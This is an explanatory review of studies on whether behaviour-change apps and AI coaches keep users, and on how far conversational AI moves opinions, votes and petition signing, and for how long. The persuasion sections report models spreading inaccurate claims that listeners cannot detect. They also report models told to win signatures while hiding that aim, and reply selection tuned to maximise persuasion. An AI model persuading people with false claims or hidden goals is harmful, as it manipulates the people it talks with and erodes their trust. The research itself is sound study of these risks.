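Within the AI group, the researchers could tell half the participants, chosen at random, who was paying for the conversation and what the sponsor hoped to achieve. By repeating the conversations over several months, they could see whether people grew more suspicious as they learned how the AI argued. They would have to include people who left early in the results, or the AI would seem to provoke less resistance as its most annoyed users dropped out.

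## Why do behaviour-change apps lose their users, and do AI coaches keep them?

The benefit of an app can shrink in two ways. People may stop using it, or they may carry on using it but respond to it less. User retention captures only the first loss. The effect across everyone who ever started depends on both:

average gain = (share still using × their gain) + (share who left × the gain they kept)

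Suppose 100 people download a walking app. After six months, 30 of them still use it and walk 10 minutes a day more than they would without it. The other 70 have stopped using it but still walk 2 minutes a day more out of habit. The average gain across all 100 people is (30 × 10 + 70 × 2) / 100 = 4.4 minutes a day, but a developer who looks only at current users will report 10.

### How quickly people leave

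*Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) studied 93 Android apps for anxiety, depression or emotional wellbeing, each with at least 10,000 installs. The data came from a panel of phone users who had agreed to let a company record their app use anonymously. For the median app, 3.9% of the people who opened it on the first day opened it on day 15, and 3.3% on day 30. Most of the loss therefore came in the first two weeks.

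These figures date from 2017 and 2018, and they count only people who opened the app on that day. Someone who meditates with an app every Sunday would count on one day in seven. Median retention on day 30 also varied by type of app, from 6.1% for trackers and diaries to 4.7% for meditation and 0.0% for breathing exercises. Some people may have left the breathing apps because they had learned the exercise, so leaving isn't always a failure.

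Baumel and colleagues point out that a self-help app requires effort during everyday life, when motivation fluctuates and other activities compete for a person's time. People tend to use such programmes little without human support. Trials make retention look better because researchers phone the participants, ask them to complete assessments and often pay them. Volunteers for a trial are also keener than people who download an app on a whim.

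Some apps do much better. Active 10 is a free app from England's public health authorities that tracks brisk walking and lets users set targets. Yerrakalva, Hajna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the NHS active 10 walking app intervention through time-series analysis*, report on 308,028 people who used it between July 2021 and January 2024. Of these, 65% were still using it after four weeks, 35% after six months, 21% after twelve months and 6% after two years. The team suggests that people stay because the app is free and officially backed. Part of the gap between Active 10 and the mental health apps probably comes from how researchers counted users. About 60% of the Active 10 users whose walking the team analysed opened the app less than once a week, so a count of who opened it on day 30 would have missed most of them.

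The long-term retention figures for Active 10 are probably too low. In the analysed group of 201,668 people, 10% used the app for more than two years, but only people who had downloaded it by January 2022 could have done so. Counting only those people raises the share to roughly a quarter. The 6% figure for all users is probably too low for the same reason.

### What happens among people who stay

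Before they downloaded Active 10, users averaged 12.3 minutes of brisk walking a day. On the day of the download this rose by 9.0 minutes. Among people still using the app after 30 months, it was 4.5 minutes above the starting level, which gives a persistence share of 50%. (The 4.5 matches a straight-line decline of 0.15 minutes a month. The real decline was faster in the first month and slower afterwards.)

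This result overstates the app's effect because it excludes people who had stopped using it. Users who stayed for six to twelve months initially gained 9.9 minutes of walking, compared with 7.8 for those who left within three months. The average gain would therefore have risen as weaker responders left, even if nobody's walking had changed after the first day. Dropout seems to have biased the rate of decline only modestly, since walking fell at a similar pace among people who used the app for similar lengths of time. These figures don't cover what people did after they left.

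The study also had no control group. People often download a walking app because they have decided to walk more, and some would have walked more without it. Phones also record walking only when people carry them, and someone who has just installed a walking app has a reason to carry their phone.

A Google trial shows how much a control group can matter. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) sent daily prompts to some users of Fitbit activity trackers and none to others. In the first month, people who got no prompts walked about 390 steps a day more than in the month before, while those who got the most effective prompts walked about 680 more. The most effective prompts therefore added about 300 steps a day, but without a control group they would have appeared to add 680.

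The next table combines both losses for Active 10. It takes the gain among users at face value and assumes that everyone who left immediately went back to walking as much as they had before.

| Time since download | Still using the app | Gain among users (minutes a day) | Average gain across all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35% | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 21% | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| 24 months | 6% | 5.4 | 0.3 |

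The assumption about people who stop using an app may be too harsh. Yerrakalva and colleagues describe British walking trials in which people received a pedometer, a handbook and a diary for 12 weeks, some with a nurse's support. Up to four years later, they were still doing 24 to 28 more minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a week than the control group. The trials didn't use an app, but an effect can outlast the tool that produced it, just as energy savings outlasted Opower's letters.

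### Effects that start small

Randomized trials avoid most of these problems if they follow everyone, including people who stop using the app. *Post-intervention durability of standalone digital behavior change interventions for physical activity* (Zeng, Li and Zhang, 2026) reviewed 17 such trials with 8,990 adults. The programmes were mostly websites, with some phone apps and activity trackers, and none included face-to-face coaching. Every trial measured activity when the programme ended and at least once more, up to a year later.

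Zeng and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size.

| When researchers measured activity | Trials | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the programme | 9 | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| Up to 3 months later | 8 | 0.16 | −0.01 to 0.33 |
| 3 to 6 months later | 3 | 0.15 | −0.04 to 0.34 |
| More than 6 months later | 5 | 0.13 | 0.00 to 0.26 |
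| Longest follow-up in each trial | 13 | 0.13 | −0.01 to 0.26 |

Only the effect at the end of the programme was statistically significant, and only just. But the averages barely changed with time (g = 0.14 and 0.13), and Zeng and colleagues found no clear decay, so the results don't show that the effect later vanished. The effect was small from the start. At g = 0.14, about 56% of the people who got a programme would be more active than the average person who did not, compared with 50% if the programme did nothing.

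Dropout may partly explain why the effect was already so small when the programmes ended. If half the participants stop logging in during the second week, the average at the end of a three-month programme includes their lack of progress, which leaves a smaller effect to fade afterwards. The trials can't confirm this, because they recorded use inconsistently. Many also left it unclear whether people could still open the website or app during the follow-up, so some of the apparently lasting effect may come from continued use.

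Other problems could make the estimates too high or too low. Zeng and colleagues judged only one of the 17 trials to be at low risk of bias, and many relied on participants to report how much they exercised. The rows of the table also draw on different sets of trials, so they don't follow the same people over time. The data are consistent with a small lasting benefit or almost none.

### Prompts that arrive at the right moment

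App developers have tried to get a stronger response with just-in-time prompts, which are notifications sent when the person can act on them. For example, an app may suggest a short walk to someone who has been sitting at a desk for an hour.

Researchers tested such prompts in HeartSteps, a 42-day trial with 37 sedentary adults. Five times a day, at times the participants had chosen, the app randomly suggested a walk of a few minutes (30% chance), suggested a minute or two of movement (30%), or sent nothing (40%). It also sent nothing if the person was driving or already walking.

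Researchers call this a micro-randomized trial because it randomizes each occasion instead of each person. Each participant had up to 210 occasions, so the researchers could compare what the same people did with and without a prompt and see how the difference changed from week to week.

Yu and Qian (2024), in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, reanalysed the step counts minute by minute. People began to respond about 10 minutes after a prompt, and the effect had faded by about minute 40. Over the whole trial, a walking suggestion raised steps in the next half-hour by about 22%. It roughly doubled them at the start, but the effect trended down to zero after about four weeks. When they looked at particular situations, such as weekdays or after a spell of sitting, the prompts worked mainly in the first ten days or so. The suggestions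 to move briefly had no detectable average effect on steps, and people stopped responding to them even sooner.

A likely explanation is habituation, where people respond less to a signal the more often they meet it. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) also mentions burden, since five interruptions a day may become annoying. A more hopeful possibility is that people had started to walk at those times without a prompt, which would shrink the difference between prompted and unprompted occasions even though the prompts had succeeded. The HeartSteps analysis can't rule this out, because it compares only the hour after each occasion. Opower's customers also reacted less to each new letter while their total savings kept growing.

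HeartSteps had only 37 participants, so its result could have been due to chance, but other researchers saw the same pattern. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* (Figueroa, Deliu and colleagues, 2022) found that any positive effect of the texts on the steps of 93 students decreased with time.

Choosing messages more cleverly might slow the decline. Google's trial enrolled 13,463 unpaid Fitbit users for 60 days and compared three ways of choosing one message a day from the same library. One group got random messages. Another got messages matched to obstacles they had reported in a questionnaire at the start. The third got messages chosen by an algorithm that learned which messages and times of day led to more steps in the next 24 hours.

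Random messages and messages matched to the questionnaire had no detectable effect compared with no messages. The messages chosen by the algorithm added 296 steps a day in the first month and 210 in the second, or roughly two or three minutes of walking. In the second month, they were no longer detectably better than random messages, a comparison the researchers had chosen in advance as one of their main tests.

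Lee and colleagues think the effect weakened because they rewarded the algorithm only for the next day's steps, not for keeping people active or interested over a longer period. But the fall from 296 to 210 may be due to chance, since their analysis of daily steps found no clear decline relative to the control group. They could analyse only 57% of the people who enrolled. Most of the others had withdrawn, worn the tracker too little or turned out to be ineligible, so the result mostly applies to people who stayed.

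The questionnaire's failure suggests that people tire of prompts partly because the prompts don't fit their surroundings. Users gave the lowest ratings to messages about physical opportunities for exercise, and their comments suggest that these messages often relied on pavements or stairs that weren't there. A language model could ask users what is available nearby before suggesting an activity.

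### Do language-model coaches keep people longer?

There is little evidence that language-model coaches improve user retention, and no trial has yet shown that their effects on behaviour last longer than those of older apps. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative test because it compared the same exercise app with and without a language model. Both versions had weekly plans, reminders and a lock-screen picture of a garden that grew as the user exercised. One version also had a chatbot called Beebo, which discussed users' goals with them, helped them change their plans and wrote personal notifications.

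The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to one of the versions for four weeks. Those with the chatbot spent 5.6 times as long in the app as the others. Their daily use fell by about two-thirds, from 428 seconds on the first day to 146 on the last, while the other group's fell by about nine-tenths, from 126 seconds to 12. Talking to a chatbot takes time, but the chatbot group also spent longer on the app's other screens.

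This result is promising for attention, but it is weak evidence about retention. Only two people dropped out, both in the first week, but Jörke and colleagues paid participants between $126 and $250, monitored their use and called them after a week to check that they were taking part. The study doesn't show whether people would talk to such a coach outside a paid study.

The chatbot had no visible advantage in how much people moved. Both groups became much more active than before the study, and the share who met the recommended 150 minutes a week roughly doubled. Daily steps increased by 692 less in the chatbot group, though chance could explain this. Activity held up better from week to week in the chatbot group, which could be an early sign of a longer-lasting effect, but that difference may be chance too. Jörke and colleagues note that detecting a small difference would have taken hundreds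 of participants.

Participants who talked to the chatbot did report a larger increase in their belief that their activity was good for them. This fits with health messages, which also change beliefs more than behaviour. In interviews, people in both groups mostly credited the plans, the reminders and the garden with keeping them on track. Many liked the chatbot's gentle tone, but others wanted it to push them more, and one complained that it "was talking me out of doing the work".

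Few other trials use objective measurements. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* (Silacci, Boldi and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies of language models that support exercise. Only three measured activity objectively, and only two, including the *Bloom* trial, followed people over a sustained period.

The other was Silacci and colleagues' own six-month trial of 280 young adults. Some had a human exercise partner, some had a partner simulated by a language model, and a control group had no partner. Participants felt a stronger working alliance, or sense of pursuing shared goals, with the simulated partners. Yet those with human partners took more steps than those with simulated ones, and having a partner did not increase steps overall compared with the control group. The trial also lost 54% of its participants. In interviews, people described the AI's support as steady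 and said human partners made them feel accountable. That accountability may be hard to reproduce in software, because skipping a run with a friend means letting the friend down.

In the third study, a trial with 66 people, a chatbot that used humour raised users' step counts compared with both a plain chatbot and no chatbot. The plain chatbot did no better than no chatbot. Humour may have kept people interested, since engagement statistically accounted for part of the difference. But Silacci and colleagues note gaps in how the trial reported randomization and dropout.

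*The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* (Fu, Burns and colleagues, 2026) is a broader review that includes chatbots older than today's language models. It covered 43 studies published before March 2024, of which 14 were randomized. Of 120 comparisons, 98 favoured the chatbot, but this count gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one. Ten studies had people use the chatbot just once, and only three lasted 24 weeks or more. The findings on long-term effects were inconsistent.

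A further problem with wellbeing apps is that their results usually depend on what people report about themselves. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-week trial of Flourish, an app with an AI wellbeing coach, with 486 American students. About half got the app and the rest went on a waiting list. By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others (d = 0.33). They also reported small relative gains in measures such as belonging and resilience, but the app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

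Students on a waiting list know they are missing out, and students with a new app may feel they ought to report some benefit. Google's trial shows how loosely people answer such questions. In its exit survey, 49% of respondents in the control group said they would recommend the prompts to friends or family, although they had never received any.

Cachia and colleagues asked students to use Flourish at least twice a week. They report that students used it on an average of 3.49 days a week, and take this as a sign of the app's appeal. But the standard deviation is 3.46 days, almost the largest possible for a number between 0 and 7. Either nearly all the students were daily users or non-users, or one of the figures is wrong. The study had no follow-up after the six weeks. Two of its authors work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it.

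A coach that people abandon after a month could still be worthwhile if they keep the habit they formed, but showing this would take a long follow-up that includes the people who left. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for another randomized trial of an AI exercise assistant, which combines a language model with just-in-time prompts. Companion chatbots, which people seek out for company, may keep their users for different reasons.

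### When people need to act only once

Retention matters much less for a vaccination, because the person needs to keep using the app only until the appointment. In *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation (SIV-ChatGPT)*, Wang, Tsang and colleagues (2025) offered a chatbot to 45 people in Hong Kong aged 65 or over who had not yet had that season's flu vaccine. For a month, they could ask it anything about the vaccine. GPT-4o answered each question using relevant entries retrieved from a set of expert-prepared answers.

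After three months, 15 of the 45 people (33%) had been vaccinated, against 8 of 55 (15%) in a comparison group. Everyone who said they had been vaccinated produced a receipt, so this was a change in behaviour and not just in what people said.

The cause of the change is less certain, because the study did not randomly assign people to the chatbot. The comparison group came from a separate study that tracked older people's health behaviour. People who agree to try a chatbot about flu vaccines may be more open to vaccination than people who agree to a general health survey. The chatbot group also had an extra phone interview after a month, and its questions about vaccination could have acted as a reminder.

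The gap of about 19 percentage points is twice the gain from the Danish vaccination letters, which is another reason to suspect that the chatbot was not the only cause. The estimate is also very imprecise because the study included so few people. After adjustment for one difference between the groups, the odds of vaccination were 2.7 times as high with the chatbot, but the interval runs from 1.01 to 7.35.

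Among the 45 people offered the chatbot, 15 of the 37 who used it got vaccinated, and none of the eight who never opened it did. This doesn't show that the chatbot caused the difference, since people who had already ruled out the vaccine had little reason to ask about it. Wang and colleagues call for a full randomized trial. Such a trial should include a group who get a simple reminder, because text messages already raise vaccination rates and don't depend on anyone starting a conversation.

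## How far does AI move opinions, and how long does the change last?

Trials of AI coaches are few and mostly small. Experiments on opinions are far larger, because an opinion takes only a minute to measure. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with it at the start.

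A short text can produce much of this effect. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5, one of OpenAI's largest models at the time, moved readers by 6.9 points, about two-thirds of the 10.5 points that a conversation with the same model moved people. Both figures are well above the 2.6 points that the best intervention in the 63-country climate experiment added to policy support, though most people had already heard a lot about climate change.

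### What makes a model more persuasive?

People often worry that AI will become more persuasive by getting bigger or by learning about each listener. Hackenburg and colleagues tested both, and also varied the models' instructions and their post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from its initial mass of text.

| Change to the AI | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
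|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.50 |
| Sending the most promising of several replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| Sending the most promising of several replies (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

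The team trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move the person most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. A campaign with little money could use this method, and the safeguards on commercial models wouldn't stop it.

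The figure for computing power is an average across all the models. Among commercial models, which differ in their post-training, the bigger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

Personalisation added less than a point with every method the team used, including training the models on people's age, politics and reasons for their views. Perhaps these details add little because people state their objections during the conversation anyway, and the model can respond to them.

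Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than any other instruction. Telling it to appeal to the listener's own moral values worked worse than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to claim density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, such as statistics or statements about what a law does. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change, and claim density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion between versions of the AI.

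When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But when the team told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Overall, the newer version was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

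The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the models persuade. When the team told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive.

Combining the most persuasive settings produced an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. These versions made 22.5 claims per conversation, and the fact-checker rated 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average version. Nobody had told these models to mislead. They seemed to persuade rationally, by offering reasons and evidence, but people can't properly weigh evidence that is false.

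### Can AI change votes?

Most of the 707 issues were policies that people rarely think about, whereas American voters in 2024 had been hearing about Donald Trump for years. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election.

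AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that, among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters by 1.51 points. (Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, gave Science in Poland a figure of 2.3.) Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

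Some results compare people whose chatbots argued for opposite sides, which makes the effect look larger. In Canada, people who talked with the chatbot supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked with the one supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. Compared with their answers before the conversation, the gain was 5.0 points. The smaller figure is a better guide to what would happen if only one party used a chatbot.

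A shift on a 100-point scale also may not change a vote. A referee for the journal, reviewing an earlier draft called *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), pointed out that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. The American results partly address this objection, though they measure stated voting intentions rather than votes. The share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after talking with the chatbot that supported her, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after talking with the one that supported him.

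The Canadian experiment gives further evidence that facts matter. Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots not to use facts, and the one supporting Poilievre then raised his vote by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 7.2 when it could use them. The ban made no detectable difference to Carney's vote, or to either candidate's vote in Poland, so facts may matter more in some contests than in others.

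AI may have more effect when people know less about the subject. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, reports shifts of 10 points or more in another of the team's experiments, on a Massachusetts ballot measure about legalising psychedelic drugs. Most voters had probably thought much less about the measure than about Trump.

According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the voter experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a chatbot that hid its purpose might have changed their opinions more.

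### AI against expert persuaders

Showing that AI argues better than a skilled person requires comparing the two directly, because beating a leaflet or a television advertisement doesn't prove it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made this comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026. Participants rated one of 10 British policy proposals, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers told all the persuasive AIs, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to argue with information.

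| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, the AI did better by 4.6 points.

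Forty-three of them then spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about half as many claims again, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. (The 4.1-point lead in the last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same study. Measured in that way, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0.)

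The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore tested a version of the AI that wrote replies of human length at human speed. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

This is better evidence that claim density matters than the earlier correlations, because people were randomly assigned to the slower AI. The restriction reduced the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

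But claim density can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation and were as persuasive as the slower AI, which made 12. Their claims must have been more persuasive individually, or they must also have persuaded people in some other way. The restriction also changed both the length and the speed of the replies, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

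Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were very poor at noticing false claims. People whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were also associated with about the same amount of persuasion.

Many people changed sides. Of those who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with people, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, the AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did.

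The comparison may slightly understate how persuasive people can be. The researchers blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so the debaters couldn't use arguments they had written in advance. All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked with, and a family doctor or close friend might do better.

### How much remains after a few weeks?

The studies measured all of these effects within minutes of the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study also measured some participants' opinions again a month later. By then, 36% or 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained, depending on the set of conversations.

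Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month later. About 34% of the initial shift in candidate preference remained. The estimate falls to 25% if we assume that the 16% who didn't return had all gone back to their original view.

This method tracks changes within individuals, so it can't fully separate the chatbot's lasting effect from other reasons their views changed. Directly comparing people assigned to opposite chatbots avoids that problem. In that comparison, a similar share of the effect persisted (26%), but the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero. In their commentary, Vargiu and Nai treat the one-third figure as an answer to critics who suspected that the shifts were fleeting. The British result is stronger evidence that the shifts last.

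Two shorter studies found little or no decay. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below.

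Forty-seven people came back about two weeks later. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating had fallen from 7.48 to 6.98 on the day, and by the follow-up it was 6.81. Ratings of the other acts had also fallen by then, from 5.58 to 5.38. Subtracting the change in those ratings at each point leaves an effect of 0.47 points both on the day and at the follow-up, so the effect lasted but didn't grow, although Teng and colleagues describe it as growing stronger.

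The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to be milder the second time, so some of this shift could have happened without the chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled this out, but randomising the direction of each argument would have been safer.

In the second study, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) tried to make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. They randomly assigned 400 people to a conversation about intellectual humility or an unrelated one of the same length. In the humility conversation, the model explained the idea, asked questions and had people think of their own examples. On a seven-point questionnaire, the humility group gained 0.187 points more than the other group, and the difference was the same two weeks later.

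The effect could have shrunk by almost half between the two measurements without the study detecting it, because the interval around the change extends about 0.09 points in either direction. People also rated their own humility, and a lesson on its value may make them want to appear humble.

Two weeks may be too short to see much decay. The subject may also affect how long the change lasts. After a conversation about a party or a tax, people keep hearing the other side from the news and their friends, but hardly anyone will argue with them about a hypothetical case involving a manager's relative.

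### What was left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from the expert comparison to a follow-up survey. In the three studies on attitudes, 2,782 people, roughly two-thirds of the original participants, rated the same proposals again. About ten months had passed for most of them, and about five for those in the canvasser study.

The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), so about 14% of it remained. Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't registered a plan for this follow-up in advance. But they found the same result when they allowed for dropout, and people who had talked with an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked with a human.

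Even a small effect that remains months later suggests that at least some people changed their minds. Someone who agreed only to please the researchers, or who clicked without thinking, would have little reason to give a similar answer after that long.

The one-month and ten-month results don't fit a steady rate of decay. Suppose that 40% of the effect survives each month, roughly the share that remained after the first month in the 2025 study. After n months, the share left would be:

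share left = 0.4ⁿ

At that rate, 16% of the effect would remain after two months and 0.01% after ten. An effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point after ten months, but 1.9 points remained.

The 2025 study's result and the 14% left after ten months fit together if the effect drops to 40% in the first month and then keeps about 89% of its size from each month to the next. If the effect instead shrank at a steady rate to 14% after ten months, about 82% would remain after the first month, roughly twice what the 2025 study found.

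| Months after the conversation | 40% survives each month | 82% survives each month | 40% after the first month, then 89% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 82% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 55% | 32% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 30% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 14% | 14% |

Decay would slow like this if people differed in how firmly they were persuaded. Some may agree during the conversation but return to their old view within days, while others may remember one good argument and keep using it. The average effect would then fall quickly as the first group changes back, and more slowly once most of the remaining effect comes from the second group.

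This pattern is pieced together from two studies, because nobody measured the same people at both one month and ten months. The one-month figure comes from GPT-4o, while the ten-month figure comes mostly from newer models, in longer conversations about different issues. If the newer models' effects held up much better in the first month, a steady rate of decline could explain the results.

The ten-month estimate is also imprecise, with an interval running from about 3% to 26% of the original effect. If the effect did fall to 40% in the first month, decay must have slowed after that, to a loss of somewhere between about 5% and 25% of the remaining effect each month.

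### Does human persuasion fade faster?

The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 at the follow-up, with an interval (−1.1 to 1.9) that includes zero. They kept about 5% of their effect, compared with the AI's 14%. The AI's lead over them shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4).

This doesn't establish that AI keeps a larger share of its effect than human persuaders do. If the human persuaders had also kept 14% of their effect, they would have had about 1 point left, which is well within their interval. The AI's lead would then have been about 0.8 points, which is within the interval for that lead. The AI may have stayed ahead only because it moved opinions further to begin with.

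Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, though there was some reason to expect it to. Long, rapid replies leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to be less stable.

Teng and colleagues suggest that AI's influence may last longer than people's, because earlier research found that the effects of social conformity usually disappear within about three days. But conformity means shifting towards what other people think, often without hearing any reasons, so it is a poor comparison for a conversation based on arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which human canvassers durably changed political attitudes through long conversations, although the canvassers in their own study had no detectable effect after about five months.

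## Can AI get people to act as well as agree?

A campaign that needs signatures or money gains little from a 10-point shift in opinion if nobody acts on it, and health research on the intention–behaviour gap suggests that many people won't. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could get people to sign real petitions. Their two experiments involved 14,779 British adults and petitions on topics including nuclear weapons, facial recognition, child poverty and pig welfare.

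Each person rated their support for one petition and then talked by text with a model for about seven minutes. The researchers had told the models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, to get the person to sign without revealing that this was the aim. Afterwards the researchers asked in a survey whether the person wanted to sign. To be counted as signing, anyone who said yes had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition and press a button. A control group got the same chance to sign after talking with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling.

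The table shows how much the persuasive conversations added in each experiment.

| What people could do | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Direct a sum of money to the petition's organisation instead of another charity | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Donate some of their own bonus | +4.9 pp of the bonus (8p) | not measured |
| Click a screen up to 100 times to raise money | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

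Most of these effects are solid, but the increase in clicks was no longer distinguishable from zero when the child-poverty petition was excluded. The second row shows which charity people chose, not whether they gave more.

The smaller effects on donations and clicks may mean that people are harder to persuade when an act demands more of them. But the researchers had told the models to get signatures, not donations, so any money raised was a by-product.

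It's not clear why the second experiment had a larger effect on signing. The same instruction to argue with facts about the issue added about 12 points in the first experiment and 16 in the second, so newer models or different petitions probably explain part of the increase.

The control group also rated the petition at the start but heard no case for signing it, so these figures show the effect of a conversation relative to no persuasion. A leaflet might have produced some of the same signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier petition experiments and found that the AI's effects matched or exceeded many of those from face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though the earlier studies differed too much for a close comparison.

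### Opinions and signatures move separately

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not also win the most signatures, though they should have if people signed because the AI had changed their minds. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18.

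These correlations are weak evidence by themselves because they rest on so few points. With eight strategies, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The randomly assigned instructions provide better evidence. In the first experiment, models told to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models given a random mix of other instructions. But the two groups raised signing by almost the same amount, about 12 and 13 percentage points respectively.

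The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was again among the best ways to change opinions, but it increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act added 21.2 points. Leading them from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge added 20.6. Letting the AI choose freely among all the strategies added the most, 23.7 points.

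The participants' own accounts fit this pattern. Where people said they had learned more from the conversation, support for the petition had risen more (r = 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second). Reported learning had no such link with signing it (r = −0.15 and −0.16).

Facts still led people to act. The worst strategy produced about two-thirds as many extra signatures as the best, whereas some strategies barely changed opinions. For an act as easy as signing, having a seven-minute conversation that ends in a request seems to matter more than the kind of argument used.

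### People who already agreed

Hackenburg and colleagues found a likely reason for the mismatch when they split participants by their original views. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already supported it.

Suppose 100 people talk with an AI about a petition to protect trees. Forty of them already support it. Their ratings of the petition hardly change, but 12 more of them sign than would have without the conversation. The other 60 raise their ratings by one point on a seven-point scale, but only two more of them sign. The AI has changed 60 opinions and gained 14 signatures, but 12 of those signatures came from people whose opinions hardly changed. A version with better facts might raise the other 60 people's ratings by two points and still gain no more signatures.

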